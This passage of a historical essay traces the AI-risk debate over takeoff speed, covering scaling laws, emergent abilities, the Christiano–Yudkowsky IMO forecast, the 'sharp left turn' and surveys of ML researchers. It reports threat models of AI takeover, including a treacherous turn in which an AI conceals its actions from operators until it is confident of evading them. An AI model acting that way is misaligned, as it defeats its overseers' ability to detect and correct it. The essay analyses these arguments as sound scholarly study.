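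Hanson's position had barely moved. He argued from an outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases rather than from its details. Because progress in most fields is incremental and earlier AI booms had come to little, he thought human-level AI was probably centuries away. He considered it reasonable for perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to the problem, but expected most early work to be wasted because nobody yet had a concrete design to study. He also feared that confident predictions of doom from the field's fans would teach the public to ignore later warnings.

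After the Go results, Yudkowsky still expected a jump and Hanson still doubted it, as in their 2008 debate. Many people in AI safety had moved towards Hanson's view of technological progress without accepting his view that the danger was slight. This pattern is better explained by new researchers joining the field than by early participants changing their minds as results came in. Two people are a tiny sample, but their positions are the best documented over the whole period.

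Ngo later moved closer to Joseph Carlsmith's view that the basic case for concern had not really changed. He added a note to his essay saying that he now saw several of his six arguments, including dangerous maximizers, target loading and prosaic alignment, as aspects of one "second species" argument. The argument is that humans control much of the world because of their intelligence, so if they build something much more intelligent, it will probably end up in control unless they find a reliable way to prevent this.

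Carlsmith and Ngo have a good case at that level of generality, since Bostrom could have accepted the same statement in 2014. But the statement leaves out how AI would gain control, which is what the takeoff dispute was about. Without a sudden jump in capability, a writer has to explain why people would fail to correct many weaker systems over a period of years. Dai's memory of early fears about competing AIs is evidence that some people already had such an explanation, but Christiano made it central to the argument for AI risk.

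## 2020 to 2022: scaling results and the renewed dispute over sudden jumps

The strongest evidence that AI improves predictably arrived in 2020, too late to have started the shift away from hard takeoff. By then "Takeoff speeds" was two years old, and Adamczewski had already described how the arguments had changed. But a team at Baidu had reported similar regularities in December 2017, and Gleave was already saying in 2019 that AI progressed mainly through greater use of computation. The 2020 results could still have reinforced or reversed the shift.

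### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power law in computing power, the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each relationship holds as long as the other two factors don't limit performance.

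"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that loss was roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is computing power. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The table applies this to a model with a loss of 3, and its last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token.

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
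|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The improvement is slow but very regular, and some trends held across more than a millionfold range. The curve must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence or unscrambling a word, without further training. This supported Christiano's claim that known methods might produce far more capable systems, and suggested that progress was less likely to depend on a missing insight of the kind Bostrom had described.

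GPT-3's implications for takeoff were less clear. OpenAI had trained smaller versions for comparison, and loss fell smoothly as the models got larger, but arithmetic improved abruptly. The second largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit additions right, while the largest got all of them right. On three-digit additions, accuracy rose from under 10% to about 80% between the same two models.

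### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

A model can improve abruptly at a task even while its loss falls smoothly, because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. In a hypothetical 20-step task, one mistake ruins the answer, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate per step. The chance of completing the task could stay near zero through the first few increases and then rise quickly.

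| Computing power | Error rate per step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10× | 20% | 1% |
| 100× | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000× | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000× | 2.5% | 60% |
| 100,000× | 1.25% | 78% |

Someone who tested only the first two models and looked at their final answers would conclude that neither could do the task, but the fourth model succeeds more than a third of the time. There is no such jump in the number of errors per step.

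In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many examples in which accuracy stayed close to chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. If such jumps are common, developers may train a larger model without knowing what it will be able to do.

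Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 family models according to how many digits were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

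Their result explains much of the abruptness but doesn't make it harmless. An engineer who needs an exact total has little use for one with a wrong digit. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the 2021 debates described below, made a similar point about economic value. He thought lower error rates per step could have disproportionately large effects in programming, engineering, management and persuasion, because these depend on long chains of reasoning.

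Also in 2022, researchers at OpenAI found a sudden jump while training small networks on arithmetic with remainders. The networks soon memorized their training examples but did badly on new ones. After many more rounds of training, their accuracy on new examples rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed one of these networks and found that it had been developing a general method gradually before its scores improved, although the jump looks like a small version of the sudden discovery that proponents of hard takeoff expected.

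Whether these cases count as discontinuities depends on which trend people were watching. The smooth measures show that the underlying change is often continuous, but they give warning only if someone knows in advance which measure matters and how far it has to improve before a dangerous ability appears. In 2020 nobody could tell that from a loss curve, so both sides of the takeoff dispute could accept the scaling laws.

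### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Kokotajlo had blamed the spread of Christiano's view partly on the silence of its opponents. A commenter on *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, writing for the group around Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, said the group still disagreed but had stayed silent because it had other priorities and its views had many parts to explain. Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 with a running commentary on "Takeoff speeds" and a conversation with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

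Yudkowsky's main prediction was that the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He didn't expect growth to reach 30% or 3,000% first. Growth would therefore not meet Christiano's test for slow takeoff, which was that output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky gave vaccines as an example of why the economy might not respond to better technology. Scientists could already design one in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little.

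He also argued that steady growth in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will probably get caught if it acts against them, so it waits. A slightly better system that is very confident of hiding everything can act, and it may arrive only hours after the first. He expected even weaker systems to learn to avoid whatever their operators visibly disliked, and he thought the operators would mostly take this as good news.

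This is a treacherous turn without a jump in capability. It partly answers the objection that gradual progress would bring failed attempts at deception and so give people warning. But it assumes the systems judge their own chances well. If some overestimate how well they can hide, people will catch them. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be early signs, but he expected that people who noticed would fail to solve the problem, and that if they stopped, somebody else would continue.

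Christiano based his case mainly on competition. He argued that when many people are trying to improve something valuable, the method that replaces an old one usually starts out worse, then improves faster until it overtakes it. In the online discussion that followed, his critics replied that crude cars had existed for years with little effect on the horse trade, and that an investor who extrapolated the progress of horse breeding would have lost everything. Christiano agreed that new methods replace old ones all the time. But he thought cars had displaced horses slowly, with many bad cars before the good ones, and he would be happy to expect the same of AI. One critic responded that rare jumps can still matter most if their effects are enormous.

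### Ngo and the meaning of GPT-3

Richard Ngo, who had sorted the arguments for AI safety in 2019, debated Yudkowsky in the same months. Ngo pointed out that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems much less general than people had expected to need. He thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He did not accept the same for designing molecular machinery, which he thought required a different level of ability and would give an AI real power.

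Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorized a huge number of shallow patterns. Ngo saw a continuum between memorizing patterns and understanding, because a system that has to store ever more patterns will eventually do better by learning what produces them. He admitted that he had adopted this view after the fact and had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI released its GPT models. He is one of the few people in this history who connected a change of view to a particular deep learning result, although he wasn't an early proponent of hard takeoff.

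Ngo also developed Christiano's argument about chimpanzees. He doubted there had been a major change in how the brain works, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two species separated so recently. Like AI Impacts, he gave more weight to culture. Natural selection could not favour skill at building on other people's discoveries until a culture existed to pass them on. AI systems learn from human language from the start, so they have already had most of the gain from culture. Yudkowsky still thought the same history showed that a small change can open up many abilities at once.

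Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* summarizes another dispute between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving AI) was an abstraction that described the real world well. Ngo thought it was wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about methods. He called it remarkable that gradient descent, the procedure for training neural networks, could absorb patterns so much faster than evolution could write them into genes, and said this had opened another route to some mental abilities. He considered GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games without being told the rules, more general than an animal at a comparable stage of development. But he still expected AI to reach a deeper kind of generality abruptly. One participant in a later discussion thought Yudkowsky had also moved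 towards Christiano's view of how much ordinary AI would change the world beforehand, and criticized him for not admitting it.

This is only part of what the deep-learning explanation predicts. Yudkowsky revised his view of what kind of system might become powerful, the question the results bore on most directly, but he did not revise his view of takeoff.

### Why they found so few bets

Both sides wanted predictions that would separate their views before AI became dangerous, and they had trouble finding any. Yudkowsky named several things that seemed more likely in Christiano's world than in his own:

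- Ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year.
- The world economy doubles in some four-year period before the end.
- A developer spends $10 trillion on training one AI model.

Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model before people had faced the alignment problem. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but such a bet could hardly pay out until the world was about to end, and he thought it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win any other way before 2045.

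Christiano and Yudkowsky also differed in how much they predicted about the near future. Christiano expected revenue, investment and ability to follow trends, so a break from trend would have surprised him. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly hard to predict and doubted that anyone could reliably rule out a result more than about two years ahead. He recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that definitely could not happen within two years. Only one answered, naming a test of whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Machines passed that test the year after the two-year period ended.

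In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky also said he had a more detailed picture of what GPT-style systems lacked, but he would not list the missing parts in public because a correct list might help someone build a dangerous AI. His refusal was consistent with his beliefs, but it left Ngo and everyone else without the prediction that would have best tested his theory.

### The Olympiad forecast

The one clear forecast was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano started with about 1% for 2024 and under 4% for 2025, but raised his estimate after he worked through ten past contests and found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold in some years.

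*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms the following February. An AI built before the contest had to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Neither cared about the challenge's requirement that the developer publish the system's code.

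Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this prediction.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in more detail how he would judge the result on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Luong and Lockhart (2025) described Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's account of its own result.

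| Christiano's condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fully correct answers for gold, with no partial credit | Five of six, 35 points, exactly the gold threshold | Five of six, 35 points |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes, according to Google | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Proofs in ordinary or formal language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Defensible grading | Official IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree |
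| Built before 15 July and not adjusted after the developers saw the problems | Announced on 21 July | Announced slightly earlier |

The last condition depends partly on trust. Christiano had said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and nothing suggested it had adjusted the system after failing. Both announcements came within that week. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not check the system that produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that extra time, outside tools or choosing among several attempts can greatly change such a result, and he declined to comment on results whose method the developers had not disclosed beforehand. Christiano's terms, however, allowed a system to generate many candidate proofs and choose one by an automatic rule.

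On these terms Yudkowsky's side of the forecast won. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. The prediction about the hardest problem did not come true. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither system solved it. Google's systems had reached silver in 2024 by solving four problems, but they needed experts to translate the questions and two to three days of computation.

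### How much the result should change anyone's mind

The standard way to score two forecasters is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Ratio | Equal trust of 50–50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 67–33 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 52–48 for Christiano |

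A factor of two is one bit of evidence, which Christiano had agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn. He initially suggested that readers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky, but withdrew the suggestion after a commenter objected that this was far too much. The ratio compares two guesses, each made after at most a few hours' thought, and a guess can be wrong even if the theory behind it is right.

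Suppose a reader thinks the guesses are equally likely to reflect the two theories of AI progress or to be noise, and that if they are noise, gold had a 12% chance under either theory. The probability of gold is then (16 + 12)/2 = 14% on Yudkowsky's theory and (8 + 12)/2 = 10% on Christiano's. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, which raises an undecided reader's credence in Yudkowsky's theory from 50% to about 58%.

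There were good reasons for such a discount. Christiano said in advance that the forecast had little bearing on his main claims. His theory makes its firmest predictions about crowded and profitable fields, but few people had invested in machine theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the forecast for different reasons, and thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. A person could therefore expect both an early gold medal and a slow takeoff.

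The systems were also lucky with the problems. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. All five problems that the systems solved were rated 25 or lower, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google's model had already solved a problem in May that was rated 30, and its specialized 2024 system had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI saw progress mainly in reliability, since the systems had one submission for each problem and made no logical errors in the five. Christiano had worried in 2022 that an AI with four chances at the contest would probably get an easy one.

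Progress in mathematics was, however, faster than many informed people had expected. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, had forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier set of competition problems by July 2025. Christiano said before the contest that public progress over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. Both winning systems were general language models, whereas Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover might win gold in an easy year.

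Christiano had also written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that AI progress depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling. That change would multiply the odds by about 2.3, slightly more than the one bit (a factor of 2) he awarded Yudkowsky. The result supports his reasoning only partly. OpenAI credited new general-purpose training methods, but also more computing power while the model worked on the problems. The move from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 also looks more like fast progress than a jump.

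### Christiano's claim about the evidence

In an online exchange in about 2023, Christiano complained that proponents of fast takeoff were not accepting evidence against their view. His slow takeoff view predicted that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. He took the fast takeoff view to predict a smaller amount, anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, which is a range of six factors of ten. If each is equally likely, and revenue has already reached $1 billion without explosive growth, then two of the six are ruled out. On the fast takeoff view, the chance of revenue getting this far was only four in six, so the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

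He also claimed a factor of more than four, but for a different hypothesis, that scaling up deep learning would transform the world. He thought people were practically certain to see rapid growth in ability, revenue and investment on the way if this was true, and had at most about a 25% chance of seeing it if it was false. His own probability that scaling would lead to transformation soon had risen from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds. A person could accept all of this and still expect a hard takeoff, because it concerns what deep learning can achieve and not how abruptly it will do so.

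His opponent in the exchange, who expected a fast takeoff, also rejected the smaller figure. He said his theory could not be used to predict the revenue of existing systems, just as the conservation of energy cannot be used to predict how fast tritium decays. He added that translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so nobody should have expected AI to stall below $1 billion. He thought language models would probably level off as assistants to skilled people. He expected a new kind of system to then learn to form new concepts and correct its own mistakes repeatedly without going astray, and he thought it might become vastly superhuman within two years of people learning how to build it.

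Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also believe that ordinary AI will not transform the world first, so they should be able to say where they expect it to stall. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the factor of 1.5, which depends on how people who expect a fast takeoff distribute their probability across possible stalling points. Someone who always expected AI to stall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in revenue has no reason to change their mind until revenue reaches $1 trillion.

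He granted that his approach could look unfair, because nothing seen in advance could count in favour of fast takeoff, which he thought predicted almost nothing until right before the end. He compared it to a dispute in which Alice says the world will end at time 1 and Bob says it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. For any time *t* before 1, Bob gives the world a probability of 1 − *t* of still existing, and Alice gives it 100%. If the world survives to the halfway point, the evidence favours Alice by two to one, and Bob can gain only if the world ends early. The comparison explains why proponents of hard takeoff could watch years of steady progress without feeling refuted, and why those years should slowly lower an outsider's confidence in their view.

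### The sharp left turn

In July 2022 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described what he considered a central problem in alignment, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point a team would train an AI whose abilities generalized far beyond its training, to subjects such as physics, biological engineering and psychology. The AI would become good enough at them to threaten the world more or less on its own, but its good behaviour in training would not generalize along with its abilities.

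His main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, and for a long time their instincts for food and sex served that end fairly well. Then people began to use their intelligence on problems that no ancestor had faced, such as flying to the moon. They also came to understand what evolution had selected them for, but they didn't adopt it as their goal and even invented contraception.

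Soares also explained the difference. A system with false beliefs about the world keeps making mistakes that reality exposes, so many different routes lead to the same general skill at reasoning. Nothing comparable corrects a system with the wrong goal, because it can pursue that goal with complete success. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems could therefore fail when people needed them most.

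Ngo's reply about culture also applies to this argument, because the sudden spread of human ability may have depended on a gain that AI systems have already had. Even if goals generalize worse than abilities, the change need not be abrupt. If it were gradual, people could see good behaviour starting to break down in systems they could still switch off.

In Soares's argument, the abrupt change could happen inside an ordinary trained network, without the AI rewriting its own code or anyone finding a missing piece of deep mathematics. Two years after GPT-3, MIRI had adapted its case to the methods that had succeeded but still expected the dangerous step to be sudden.

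## 2015 to 2023: making the case to machine-learning researchers

While MIRI continued to expect a sudden jump, other writers presented AI risk to machine-learning researchers differently. If writers dropped hard takeoff to be more persuasive, it should have disappeared first from texts for this audience, whatever they themselves believed.

An author who leaves out hard takeoff may be choosing a topic that the audience will accept, such as robots that damage property. The author may also be leaving out a premise that the conclusion doesn't need, whether or not the author believes it. Both are ordinary parts of writing for an audience. But the author may instead be letting readers think a hard takeoff is unlikely while privately expecting one. That would be deceptive, and it would mean that the published arguments had changed while the opinions behind them had not.

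### The 2015 conference and its open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for academics, company researchers and people who had written about AI risk. The programme included a session on the intelligence explosion, but the open letter that came out of the meeting didn't mention the idea. The letter described steady progress in AI and called for research on how to gain the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cited the letter and reported 8,600 signatures.

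Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote a longer list of research priorities to accompany the letter. Most of it covered subjects such as employment, law, computer security and software verification, but it also included rapid self-improvement as a potentially useful topic for long-term research. Because the letter referred readers to this list, it is hard to argue that the organizers were hiding their interest in an intelligence explosion.

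The letter's signatories included both Bostrom and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about existential risk from AI. The two could hardly have signed the same statement about takeoff. A joint letter has to leave out whatever its signatories dispute, so the omission of takeoff is weak evidence of what any of them believed about it. The organizers may well have wanted to avoid alarming researchers, but the letter gives no reason for its omissions, so this is an inference from its wording and audience.

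### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for other machine-learning researchers. The paper proposed experiments on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend.

Amodei and colleagues' main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess. It can't check with its owners about every object it might throw away. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and habits that are safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory. They thought such problems would matter more as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings.

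Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to unnecessary speculation that lacked precision, as some critics had complained. This remark covers superintelligence in general, so it would apply to a gradual catastrophe as well as to a hard takeoff.

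*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was open about its choice of topic, and it could leave out hard takeoff partly because its conclusion was much weaker than Bostrom's. It argued that accidents deserve research and said that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge. A reader could accept all of this and still consider human extinction by AI absurd. The paper therefore gave researchers a reason to work on related problems whether or not they believed any argument for catastrophe, but it did not replace the old argument with a gradual one.

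"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also acknowledged the larger worries. It cited Bostrom's book, described the work of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and suggested that its own approach would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, published his essay on prosaic AI five months later. The joint paper had left out fast takeoff, but in 2018 he discussed it at length under his own name and gave it a probability of about one third.

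"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came from a small network. Its acknowledgements thank Daniel Dewey, who had helped write the 2015 research priorities, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. A grant from the Future of Life Institute had supported Paul Christiano, one of the coauthors. The documents of 2015 and 2016 are therefore not independent of each other, and several of them could reflect the same few people's view of how to talk to researchers.

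### Open Philanthropy and Stuart Russell

In May 2016 Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, would make risks from advanced AI a priority. He wrote mainly for people who followed the organization's decisions, and only partly for machine-learning researchers. He based his case on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition does not require the change to be abrupt. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

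A funder can decide whether to spend money without settling how abrupt takeoff would be, as long as the risk is large enough either way. In 2012 Karnofsky was an outspoken critic of MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), but in 2016 he said he had since become much more concerned about AI. He seems to have started with doubts about the original case and later accepted a broader one, so he probably wasn't a believer in hard takeoff who toned down his views for outsiders.

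Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, was addressing his own field. In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short comment from 2014, he argued that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous. AI Impacts later showed this argument to survey respondents. Russell answered people who thought systems that capable were too remote to worry about with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

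That story is about how soon a breakthrough might come, and the argument about goals works at any speed of takeoff. Russell did discuss hard takeoff in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers. He warned that if one happened before researchers knew how to control slightly superhuman machines, they would have no time left to learn how. He is the clearest case of an author who left a premise out of his main argument because he didn't need it, but stated it elsewhere.

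The dates of these documents give the persuasion explanation some support. The letter and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* omitted hard takeoff well before Christiano and Grace published their main essays against it in February 2018. But AI Impacts began looking for past technological jumps in February 2015, a month after the Puerto Rico conference, so people inside the field were already questioning the premise when the outreach began. Machine-learning researchers were also less hostile to the idea than the explanation implies, though writers may have expected more hostility than there was. In 2016, the researchers' median answer was that the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

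### Asking researchers directly

Several people later tried to find out what machine-learning researchers thought of these arguments. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether they would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Neither question mentioned takeoff speed.

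The researchers were split on both arguments. About three quarters said at some point that people would eventually build AI with roughly human abilities, though many thought it would take more than 50 years. Common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work and that testing would catch faults before release.

Early critics of the gradual argument had raised much the same objections, and assuming a hard takeoff would have answered them. Leaving out that assumption may make the argument sound less like science fiction, but it also makes those objections harder to answer. People who explain the change as an effort to persuade researchers usually mention only the benefit.

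About six months later, 51% of the participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask sceptical participants about this, which probably raised the proportion who expressed interest. The interviews had no comparison group, so these figures can't show which argument had the effect, or whether any argument would have had the same effect in a long private conversation.

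In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, published a more informal account based on conversations with more than 100 academics. He recommended starting with technical problems and avoiding alarm. He was reporting his own impressions of people he happened to talk to, and he didn't use a fixed set of questions or present different arguments to comparable groups. His advice may be sound, but it may also reflect what he was good at explaining.

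### Which readings did they prefer?

In December 2022, Gates and Burns reported a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, that compared eight texts and talks. They randomly selected researchers who had published at three large conferences in 2021. About 28 people went through all eight items and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking and the session in which participants were given each item.

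| Rank | Author | Subject | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Larger AI systems can gain unexpected properties | 2 |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates | What AI researchers think about future AI and its risks | 6 |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 |
| 4–5 | John Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 7 |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell | The danger of capable systems with the wrong goals | 1 |
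| 6 | Paul Christiano | Current research on alignment | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Why deep learning could produce misaligned AI | 4 |
| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 3 |

The ranking doesn't match how much each author relied on sudden change. Carlsmith and Cotra came last, although neither's argument needs a hard takeoff. Steinhardt came first with a series on how simply making a system larger can lead to behaviour that past trends did not suggest. That is closer to a discontinuity than anything in Carlsmith's talk, but Steinhardt used examples familiar to machine-learning researchers. None of the eight items was mainly a defence of hard takeoff, so we can't tell from the study how the audience would have rated one.

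Style and vocabulary explain the results better. In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fears. Gates and Burns concluded that material by and for machine-learning researchers would be especially useful. They noted that the least popular items were favourites among people already concerned about AI risk.

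But the items differed in more than style. Readers of the LessWrong version of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about existential risk, so he may have won because he said little that anyone would dispute. Participants could also see who had written each item, and one reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, spent a whole talk on alignment and existential risk and still did well, which counts against the simplest versions of both explanations.

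The fixed order could also have affected the ratings, since every participant saw Steinhardt's material before Carlsmith's. Some differences were small. For how much participants liked the material, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. That calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, and comparing each participant's own two ratings would have been a better test.

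The larger problem is that nobody measured how much each item changed the participants' minds. A reader might have enjoyed Steinhardt's posts without being persuaded by them, or disliked Carlsmith's talk but kept thinking about it.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion also debated whether choosing arguments this way was honest. One proposed introducing ideas that fit a researcher's existing views and letting the researcher work out the less familiar implications. Another was alarmed and said people should choose arguments for their truth rather than for how convincing they are. The first replied that they would never recommend saying anything untrue and would welcome the same treatment from someone trying to convince them that AI was safe.

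This exchange is unusually direct evidence that some people thought deliberately about persuasion. The participant defended choosing a topic and an order of presentation. But the exchange took place at the end of 2022, when most of the shift had already happened, and it was about existential risk as a whole, so it cannot show why writers had stopped relying on hard takeoff several years earlier.

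### A survey on why experts disagree

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The answers below, given before anyone had read a passage, are the most relevant to the risk argument.

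| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce such AI | 27% |

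Field had taken the nine statements from 42 of Gates's interviews, using a language model to extract common objections and keeping the top nine. None was about takeoff, which suggests that speed was not among the main objections those researchers raised, although Gates hadn't asked about it. Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. This disagreement is more basic than one about takeoff, because someone who expects AI to have no goals of its own has little reason to fear it, however quickly it improves.

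The passages were an excerpt from Russell, a warning about technology in general by computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. But opinions changed very little after any of the passages, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant.

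This is weak evidence that the choice of argument makes no difference, because the groups were small. 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to the statements had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. If the spread was the same after the reading, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points to reach ordinary statistical significance, so the survey could have missed a useful effect.

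Predictions of smooth progress can also sound far-fetched, as some of the written objections show. One respondent complained of people who "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another compared such forecasts to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from the growth of computing power. Trends of this kind are the main evidence for continuous progress, so arguing for it instead of hard takeoff would not necessarily have satisfied these readers.

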